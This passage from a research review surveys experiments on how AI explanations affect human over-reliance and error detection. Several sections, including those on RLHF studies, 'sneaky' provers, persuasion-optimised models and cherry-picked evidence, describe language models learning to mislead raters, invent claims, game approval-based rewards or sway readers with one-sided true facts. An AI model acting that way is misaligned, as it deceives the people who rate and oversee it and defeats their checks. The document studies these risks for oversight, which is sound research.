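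Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. They suggest that false claims may be more novel or emotional. Honest explanations may also have mostly told people what they already believed, leaving less room for their ratings to change.

People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines after such an explanation. When the AI's conclusion did not follow from its reasons, the explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less, but the faulty logic had no significant effect for true headlines.

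At least one of the trivia items is mislabelled. Danry and colleagues list the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and classify an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. The mistake doesn't affect the results above, which come from the news headlines, but it shows that even researchers can approve a false answer when it comes with a plausible reason.

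The researchers in both studies asked for false arguments, and Danry and colleagues also kept only the best ones. An AI that makes an honest mistake might explain it less convincingly.

### What training on human approval does

Developers do not normally tell a chatbot to defend wrong answers, but reinforcement learning from human feedback could have a similar effect, because making answers look right may earn approval more easily than getting them right.

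Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. The raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

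For the story task, the researchers tried two reward models, which are models trained to predict people's ratings. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because raters mostly relied on simple tests of their own. This is how often raters accepted wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with ratings from a similar task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
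| Stories, with ratings of general chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. The raters tried just as hard after training, using their full three minutes on the stories and slightly more time on the programs. But the errors became harder to see. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more believable. The programming model also wrote more tangled code that still passed the tests raters thought to run.

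Later work has cast doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the story model was given only about the first tenth of a typical story during training. They estimated that this left out the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were never given the story, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

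They then fixed one of the three set-ups, which used general chatbot ratings. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer showed any sign of exploiting the reward. They did not repeat the part with human raters or fix the other two set-ups, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues told them that the limits were deliberate, since human raters often lack the full information too.

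The critique does not overturn the finding that people accepted more of these models' wrong answers after training, but it does mean that the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary chatbot training. The story model usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, so the story model could earn more reward almost only by arguing better. Overseers could face a similar problem if AI systems take on work that nobody can check. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct, and people accepted far fewer of those models' errors.

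*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a more recent study of such training, measured four kinds of misleading language in what models write, including paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Training on human feedback increased all four, and also increased the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, the increases in misleading language were modest, at about 4% for paltering and 10% for vague "weasel words".

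*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) covers a more extreme case, in which the model was rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs. In one set of tests with a stubborn listener, the model invented about one claim per conversation at first and more than six after 100 training steps. Chatbot developers do not reward persuasion alone, but rewarding approval comes close to it when raters cannot check the facts.

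Researchers have also tried rewarding models for explanations that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small "verifier" to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a larger "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" one to write incorrect solutions that would fool it. They repeated this cycle so that the verifier kept learning from the sneaky model's latest solutions.

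As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions, even though the training had used only the small verifier's judgements. They also became less accurate at checking the sneaky model's solutions. To benefit from this training, a developer therefore has to be confident that the deployed model behaves like the helpful one.

Making solutions easier to check can also make them less accurate, an effect researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by having one model solve the problem and a second "translator" model rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to verify. The translation is meant to be faithful to the original, so in principle it should also make the solver's mistakes easier to find. In the reported experiments, solutions became more readable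 without losing accuracy, but the researchers left tests with human readers for later.

### When a full explanation has helped

Book reviews were an exception in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its answer and confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on this task were ones that people rarely made themselves, so the benefit came on items where people needed the least help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw several obvious errors and learned to rely on the AI less. Participants also found out after each review whether they had been right, which raters of chatbot answers usually don't.

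Cohen and colleagues found a larger benefit on a harder task. After the visual puzzles, they ran an experiment in which 80 university students answered ten LSAT questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. The students fell into four groups of 20:

| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
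| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They scored 12.5 points higher than the AI alone. This may be complementarity, but no group worked without AI help, so the experiment does not show whether the students would have done worse alone.

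The evidence on error recovery is also weak. Each group made only 80 judgements about wrong answers. Students recovered on 38 of 80 with ChatGPT-5's explanations and on 22 of 80 with the answer alone. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

If the result holds up, the type of task may explain part of it. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, a reader has to translate the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this reason, but point out that the experiments also differed in their models and explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments show the same pattern more cleanly, since a highlighted path was easy to check against the walls.

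The source of the argument may also matter. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, who had deliberately written arguments for wrong options in the same style as those for right ones. ChatGPT-5's explanations defended answers it had actually chosen. A model that makes a reasoning error may leave a visible gap in its argument, whereas someone who sets out to defend a wrong answer can hide the gap. Neither study tested this directly. Looking for gaps would also not help with a prediction such as whether a student will pass, where sound reasoning can still lead to the wrong answer.

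Even with ChatGPT-5's explanations, the students failed to correct more than half of its errors.

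## Experiments that leave out part of the explanation

If a full explanation makes people accept wrong answers, one remedy is to show them less. A designer can leave out some of the AI's reasoning steps, its verdict, or the conclusion the person is meant to draw. In the Curie example, leaving out a step could mean dropping the field of the 1911 prize, so the rater has to look it up. Leaving out the verdict removes the word "true", but an argument that Curie won the physics prize twice still reveals the AI's opinion. To withhold the conclusion as well, the designer could ask the rater which field the second prize was in and let them work out what follows.

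### Missing steps

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested a form of cognitive forcing that uses partial explanations, which leave a gap for people to fill themselves. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points joined by lines of stated lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes. Both experiments gave people AI suggestions with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

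The invented examples below illustrate the principle. The AI's suggestion is wrong in both.

| | Shortest path from A to F | Correcting "Each of the players have there own locker" |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | "Take A–B–D–F" | "Each of the players have their own locker" |
| With a partial explanation | "A–B–D–F is 4 + 3 + 6 = 13. A–C–E–F is 5 + 2 + …" | "'Their' shows possession. The subject of the verb is 'each'" |
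| With a full explanation | "A–B–D–F is 4 + 3 + 6 = 13. A–C–E–F is 5 + 2 + 5 = 12" | "'Their' shows possession. The subject of the verb is 'each', which is singular" |

The full explanation of the path reveals the error, because 12 is less than 13. With the partial explanation, the reader has to find the last line on the graph and work out the total. In the grammar example, the reader of the partial explanation has to remember that "each" takes a singular verb.

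De Jong, Paananen and colleagues found that partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This suggests that showing less is not better in itself. Leaving out part of an explanation may prompt people to think, but it also removes information that could expose the AI's mistake, and in these tasks the lost information seems to have mattered more.

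The result also leaves it unclear whether the gaps helped. Partial explanations contain more information than a bare suggestion and less than a full explanation, so their results would fall between the other two even if the gaps didn't make anyone think harder. To separate the effect of the gap from that of the amount of information, researchers could compare a partial explanation with an equally informative one that doesn't ask the reader to complete anything.

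Full explanations may have done well here because they were easy to check, like the highlighted paths in the mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues. Readers need little outside knowledge to add up a path or apply a grammar rule, but they can't check a complete argument about Curie's prizes that way. It would therefore be risky to conclude from the graph and grammar tasks that full explanations are also better for questions of fact.

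The effect of an incomplete explanation depends partly on which piece is missing. Stanford HAI describes a version of the maze explanation in which the highlighted path stopped when it hit a wall, and ranks it as simpler than the complete path. The reader saw less of the AI's route, but the path ended where the AI had made its error. A designer can cut an explanation this helpfully only if the system can already detect the error, in which case the system might as well point it out.

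Language models raise the opposite problem, since they can show far more reasoning than most people want to read. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (*Explaining Too Much?*, 2026) studied reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model produces on the way to an answer. They gave 559 people ten LSAT-style questions and an AI that was right on five. One group saw only the AI's answer, a second also saw a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw a full trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer.

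| What people saw | Score out of 10 | Own estimate of score | Trust out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

People who saw full traces did worse than the other groups but thought they had done about as well. Those who saw summaries trusted the AI more than those who saw only the answer, but scored no higher. Everyone also rated their confidence after each question on a scale of 0 to 100. Confidence was about six points higher on right answers than on wrong ones among people who saw only the answer or a summary, and about five points higher among those who saw a full trace. This gap did not differ significantly between groups, so neither summaries nor full traces helped people recognise their own mistakes.

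The low scores with full traces don't show that shorter explanations are better. The answers and summaries came from GPT-5, whose full traces are not available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the third group. They chose questions on which both models scored the same, but the smaller model's reasoning could still have been harder to follow. The answer button was another difference between the groups.

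The comparison between the answer and the summary is cleaner because GPT-5 supplied both. Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions, but their groups had 20 students each, while the groups in this experiment had almost 190. Although a summary of a trace is not quite the same as an explanation written for a reader, the larger experiment gives a reason to doubt that model-written reasoning reliably helps on such questions.

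Some systems shorten an explanation by including only what distinguishes the chosen action from an alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested this with BDI agents, software that acts on explicitly programmed beliefs, desires and intentions. Participants trusted the system more when it gave contrastive explanations than when it gave full ones, although they did not consistently prefer the contrastive ones. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Since the experiment measured trust in a trustworthy system, the result is weak evidence about whether a shorter explanation would help people catch errors.

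### Evidence in place of an argument

A designer can also give people the material to make their own argument, instead of trimming the AI's. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. For each claim, participants saw the verdict and the AI's certainty score, and could open two evidence documents by clicking on boxes on the same page. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, such as a conflict between the documents. A third group got only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty score.

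For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research:

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Participants who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. An explanation made them less likely to open all the documents, but it didn't lead them to accept significantly more errors.

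These results differ greatly from those of the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which most people never clicked a link. Opening a box takes less effort than leaving for another website, and the verdict and uncertainty explanations referred to the documents directly. Checking a public claim may also have felt more important than answering a trivia question.

The design probably also encouraged participants to read the evidence, since Warren and colleagues told them it was reasonably reliable. In early trials, participants judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Some read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers instead asked whether to use the AI's verdict and set a limit of five minutes per claim. With this question, choosing "do more research" when the verdict was right isn't exactly under-reliance, since a careful person might want more evidence before publishing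 anything.

Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much over-reliance the evidence prevented. It does show that many people will read evidence that is a click away, even if they already have an explanation.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis whose final chapter is this study, distinguishes between how plausible an explanation is to a reader, how useful it is for a task and how faithful it is to the way the model reached its answer. An explanation can be plausible and still misrepresent the model's reasoning. A reader who has the source document can partly avoid this problem, because they can check a claim against it without knowing why the AI made the claim.

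Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison between evidence and argument. An AI had filled in a table with facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three science news articles. The researchers replaced some of its answers with plausible wrong ones, so that on average 30% of the answers shown were wrong. The 162 participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. One group had the whole article, another had three paragraphs from it, and the third had an AI-written explanation but no article text to check it against.

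| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although people with explanations were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers. The averages allow a rough estimate of how much worse. With *a* and *r* again as the shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, and 70% of answers right,

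accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*r*, and acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *r*).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *r*, and then *a*:

| Support | Right answers accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers rejected (estimate) | Accepted answers that were right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 74% | 89% |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 81% | 91% |
| AI explanation | 98% | 41% | 79% |

People given explanations accepted well over half of the errors. They also accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of those mistakes, so their accuracy looks respectable. People given paragraphs caught about twice as many errors but also rejected about one right answer in six, a trade-off that would suit an auditor.

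The experiment put the explanations at some disadvantage. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected. Participants who took the explanation for an independent check had good reason to defer to it. An AI free to disagree might have done better. The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the support provided, so the results describe people who looked at it.

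When the answer was a list or summary, people with the whole article were more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with paragraphs, but this difference was not significant. The groups did not differ in accuracy on simple answers such as a location. Three paragraphs can easily show where a study took place, but they may not cover every threat to an animal that the article mentions.

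Participants in both experiments saw the AI's answer throughout, so neither experiment tested showing the evidence alone. Jain and colleagues removed the verdict and found that raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw only the evidence. Other researchers have tried explanations without a recommendation as a way to teach.

### Turning the conclusion into a question

An interface can withhold the AI's conclusion and ask the reader about the crucial step. For the argument "Crime fell after the city hired more police, so the new police reduced crime," an ordinary explanation would be that the argument is invalid because something else could have caused the fall. The interface could instead ask, "If crime falls after a city hires more police, does it follow that the police caused it?" This question directs the reader to the same step but leaves them to judge the inference.

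Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this kind of question with 204 people who judged whether statements were logically valid. People who saw questions were better at recognising flawed statements than those who saw an ordinary causal explanation and those who got no feedback from the AI.

The AI in this experiment was always correct, so nobody could over-rely on it, and people who were given explanations could only make mistakes by not believing them. The questions therefore reduced under-reliance. Perhaps people are more willing to accept a flaw they have found themselves. Questions could help an overseer who tends to dismiss good advice, but the experiment doesn't show that they help anyone catch a faulty AI.

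The wording may also have helped simply by making readers suspicious, since "Does it follow?" suggests that it doesn't. A reader who suspected every statement would recognise more of the flawed ones. An AI that wrongly doubted a sound argument could ask the same question, and the reader might look for a flaw that wasn't there. A fair test for overseers would include sound arguments and an AI that sometimes asks misleading questions.

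### Persuasion by selection

The main objection to all these formats is that the AI still chooses what people see. If it asked whether Curie shared the 1903 prize, the rater would check a true but irrelevant detail. It could also misdirect the rater by showing two accurate quotations about the prizes, without any argument or verdict.

An AI can mislead a reader by showing only some of the true evidence. Suppose a reader starts at 50% on a claim, and ten independent facts bear on it, four in favour and six against. Each fact doubles or halves the odds that the claim is true. A reader who saw all ten would end up with odds of one to four, or 20%. If the AI showed only three of the supporting facts and the reader took them for a fair sample, the odds would be eight to one, or 89%. A reader who knew that the AI could find three supporting facts for almost any claim should stay at 50%.

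Leaving facts out of an explanation can mislead people even when no one intends to persuade them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* describes a scenario in which an agent flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with flipping the pancake by throwing it, and left out the fact that the pancake was ready to be flipped, because that is a reason to flip it by either method. But someone who wondered why the agent flipped the pancake at all would need that fact.

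Research on persuasion suggests the danger is real. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that language models can promote falsehood as well as truth, and points to growing evidence that chatbots persuade people by supplying relevant evidence. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which voters debated a chatbot. In the American trials, conversations of about six minutes shifted support for presidential candidates. These chatbots could argue as well as cite facts, so the results don't show how much a silent selection of documents would sway people.

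Irons and colleagues came close to testing this by accident. They chose the three paragraphs with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, and the query included the AI's answer. When the answer was wrong, participants therefore saw paragraphs chosen partly for matching its wording. By the estimate above, participants still rejected about four in five wrong answers.

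That is reassuring about ordinary search but is a weak test of persuasion. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, and no selection of paragraphs from an article about Scotland could support that. BM25 also selects passages by matching words, so it can't leave one out because it undermines an answer. A more capable AI could look for the passages most likely to convince a reader, and on a disputed question with thousands of sources, it would have many true ones to choose from.

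Warren and colleagues raise the same worry about cherry-picked evidence. Some of their participants noticed when an explanation did not fit the documents, but the documents were short enough to read in full. Participants also took statistics as a sign of a reputable source, although the researchers had hidden where the documents came from. An AI could exploit this by choosing passages that contain numbers.

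A direct test would show one group of people genuine passages that an AI chose to defend a wrong answer, with no argument or verdict. A second group would see passages chosen without regard to the answer, and a third could search the whole collection. If the first group accepted many more wrong answers than the others, the selection alone would be misleading them. None of the experiments above made this comparison. Until someone does, giving people access to the full source is a sensible safeguard. However, it only helps those who have time to use it, and an AI that chooses the source can still choose a one-sided one.

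### Who benefits

Partial explanations take more effort to use, and some people mind that less than others. Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that, on average, people with a higher need for cognition benefited more from cognitive forcing. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports similar effects in the experiments with partial explanations.

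In an experiment on loan approvals, however, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with a low and a high need for cognition, which makes the trait look less important. The evidence for choosing raters with a personality questionnaire is therefore weak.

Whether people feel able to do the task may matter more. According to de Jong, participants in the partial-explanation experiments engaged with the material when they felt capable of reasoning on their own, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. Similarly, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that explanations pointing to features of the case reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The highlighted paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study did help in hard mazes, probably because people can spot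 a wall without being good at solving mazes.

People's attitude to the AI may also affect whether they use evidence. Warren and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI less used the documents more, while those who trusted it more relied on its explanations. The correlations were small, and scepticism may have led people to read the documents or resulted from reading them. The study's figures on trust and agreement with the AI need more caution because they show a positive correlation across all participants but a negative one within each of the three groups, which is hard to reconcile when the groups barely differed in trust or agreement.

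De Jong also suggests that beginners might learn from having to reason before they see the AI's advice, whereas experts who can already judge that advice might find this tedious. A system could adapt to each person, but it would first have to assess how competent they are. People may also get used to a prompt and learn to respond without thinking, much as they dismiss repeated warnings. The experiments on missing steps and on questions can't rule this out, because most studies of such prompts last a single session.

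The dependence on ability is a problem for oversight. Shah and colleagues want AI to help with cases that people can't judge well unaided, and in those cases overseers are least able to fill in the missing part of an explanation and most tempted to accept whatever the AI suggests.

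## Experiments that delay the AI's answer or explanation

An interface can also show the full explanation but change when it appears. In the Curie example, the interface could make the rater wait 30 seconds for the AI's verdict and argument, press a button to see them, or mark the sentence true or false before they appear. A fourth design shows the AI's help only when the system predicts that it will improve the rater's answer. All four designs can give the rater time to think without seeing the AI's answer, though a rater who presses the button immediately gets very little.

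### Waiting, asking or answering first

In a 2021 experiment with 199 crowd workers, Buçinca and colleagues compared making people wait for an AI's suggestion, having them click a button to see it, and having them answer first. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the highest in carbohydrates.

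| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestions and explanation at once |
| Explanation with uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure |
| On request | A button that revealed the suggestions and explanation |
| Answer first | The suggestions and explanation after a first answer, which participants could then change |
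| Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestions and explanation after 30 seconds |

Buçinca and colleagues grouped the on-request, answer-first and wait designs as cognitive forcing, and compared them with the two designs that gave an explanation at once. These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
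|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing did not significantly change accuracy across all meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people to answer first over simply making them wait. On the stricter test of getting both ingredients right, forcing raised accuracy only from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong, and the fall in over-reliance, from 30% to 26%, was not significant.

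All the forcing designs gave explanations with the same content as the plain explanation design, but they delayed both the suggestion and the explanation. An interface that shows the suggestion immediately and delays only the explanation might not have the same effect.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 out of 5 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these differences were not significant. Ratings also did not differ significantly between the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between what people like and what reduces over-reliance, because higher trust and liking were correlated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. That correlation could also arise if trusting people follow an AI more,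 whatever the design.

The researchers then split participants by need for cognition:

| Need for cognition | Over-reliance, explanation at once | Over-reliance, forcing | Correct on AI's mistakes, explanation at once | Correct on AI's mistakes, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 57% | 8% | 29% |
| Low | 50% | 37% | 9% | 26% |

The fall in over-reliance was significant only in the high group. But the low group's accuracy on the AI's mistakes rose almost as much, so this measure is weak evidence that forcing favours people who enjoy thinking. The gap was wider when both ingredients had to be right. Accuracy then rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Forcing also lowered trust in the AI in the high group but did not change it in the low group.

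Forcing does not help with every task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Making people press a button to see the advice may also offer little protection. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found this effect whether people had requested the advice or simply saw it. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong, and people with access to it were right about a third as often as those without, yet nearly twice as confident.

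### Answering first against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured the downside of asking people for a first answer when they are in a hurry. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom, which participants could check against the rules. Participants earned one point for the best medicine and half a point for the inferior one, so the AI alone would have averaged 70% of the available points.

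In a first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without timers, but those who had worked with timers kept working just as fast after the timers were removed. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people had timers either throughout or not at all. They counted an answer as over-reliance when it matched the AI's answer and was wrong or inferior.

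| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, AI at once | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, AI at once | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, people who saw the AI's advice at once and people who answered first did not differ significantly on any measure. The puzzles were unfamiliar and everything needed to solve them was on the screen, so people may have been thinking carefully already. With timers, people who saw the advice at once were faster and over-relied on it more, but their scores were about the same. At these speeds, someone would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with immediate advice and 22 when answering first. The delay is worthwhile only if copying the AI's mistakes does enough harm to justify the slower pace.

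Some people copied the AI much more than others, and people's behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second. In an exploratory analysis of people who received a random mix of formats under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised the heavier copiers' score on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The others did about as well with immediate advice, and were faster. An interface could therefore track how often a person copies AI answers known to be wrong and delay the advice only for those who need it, but nobody in this experiment used such an interface.

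### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that decides case by case whether to give advice. In their experiment, 1,096 crowd workers estimated the risk that criminal defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Each worker judged 50 defendants, making a first estimate for each one alone. An algorithm also estimated the risk for each defendant. Noti and Chen had trained a second model on 6,250 estimates by earlier participants to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person.

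The score was one minus the distance between the final estimate and the outcome. For example, an estimated risk of 30% scored 0.7 if the defendant kept to the terms.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Adopted it exactly when it differed from theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 0.578 | 30.5% |
| At random | 0.578 | 68.3% |
| When the model predicted it would help | 0.622 | 73.5% |
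| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.653 | 72.3% |

The model chose to show advice in 37% of cases, and people made better estimates this way than with constant advice. They also outscored the algorithm, which averaged about 0.60, but not on a second measure that gave more weight to large errors. Advice at random times was no better than constant advice, so the improvement came from how the model chose when to show it.

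In the random group, people who happened to receive less advice were more likely to follow it. Swaroop and colleagues saw a similar effect without timers. People over-relied more on immediate advice when they received it on only some puzzles. Wrong advice could therefore do more harm when advice is rare than when it is routine.

Selective advice also has drawbacks for oversight. Compared with constant advice, it led people to rate fewer safe defendants as high-risk (23% instead of 38%) but more risky defendants as low-risk (51% instead of 42%). An auditor looking for dangerous faults would usually prefer to miss fewer of them, even if that meant more false alarms. The model also learned from cases with known outcomes, and overseers may not have such cases for the hardest questions. Finally, the system, rather than the overseer, decides when the overseer should reconsider their first answer.

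### Early or late access to a chatbot

With a chatbot, a designer can also choose when people may ask questions. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that varied this timing among 393 people. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in exchange for an end to lawsuits. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot during the first third of the task, some during the last third, some throughout and some not at all. About half the participants had 10 minutes and the rest had 30.

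Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document or judgement of a source's reliability, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented facts.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. In the late group, 38% made little or no use of the chatbot.

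With 30 minutes, the order reversed. People who began alone scored about a point higher than those who began with the chatbot, though no difference between individual groups was significant. There was stronger evidence that the effect of timing depended on how long people had. An extra 20 minutes added 3.9 points for people with late access and 3.0 for those with none, but only 1.2 for those with continuous access and a non-significant 0.7 for those with early access. This is good evidence that people who start with a chatbot gain less from extra time, and weaker evidence that they end up with worse essays.

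Late access to the chatbot made people's arguments more balanced but did not raise their scores above those of people without a chatbot. When given 30 minutes, both groups made about five valid arguments, but the gap between the number for and against the offer was 3.4 with late access and 4.4 without a chatbot. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added points in its favour that the chatbot had also raised.

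People with continuous access to the chatbot remembered the main ideas of about two documents, compared with about three for those who worked alone for 30 minutes. This result doesn't show whether starting alone also teaches people to do such a task better in future. The experiment also didn't test whether people catch the chatbot's errors, because the chatbot answered from the supplied documents and Zhi and colleagues found no misrepresentations when they tested it.

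### Questions before accepting a plan

A pause can also come after the AI's output appears but before the person is allowed to accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 online participants, who each reviewed five pieces of AI writing, such as a summary of a news article, along with the AI's plan for each. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the writing.

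Everyone first rated how ready the work was. One group then picked a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

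People who looked for assumptions over-relied least, and those who answered the what-if question over-relied most. The difference between these groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no question.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts even that. In that analysis, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question. People also gave more accurate feedback on tasks with planted errors, whereas the simple averages show the opposite. One possible explanation is that the analysis swapped accurate and inaccurate feedback, which would account for both contradictions.

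Overall mental workload did not differ significantly between the four groups. Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but answering both did not significantly reduce over-reliance. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the suggested answers to the assumptions question, so it partly directed how people scrutinised its own work.

### Anchoring on a first answer

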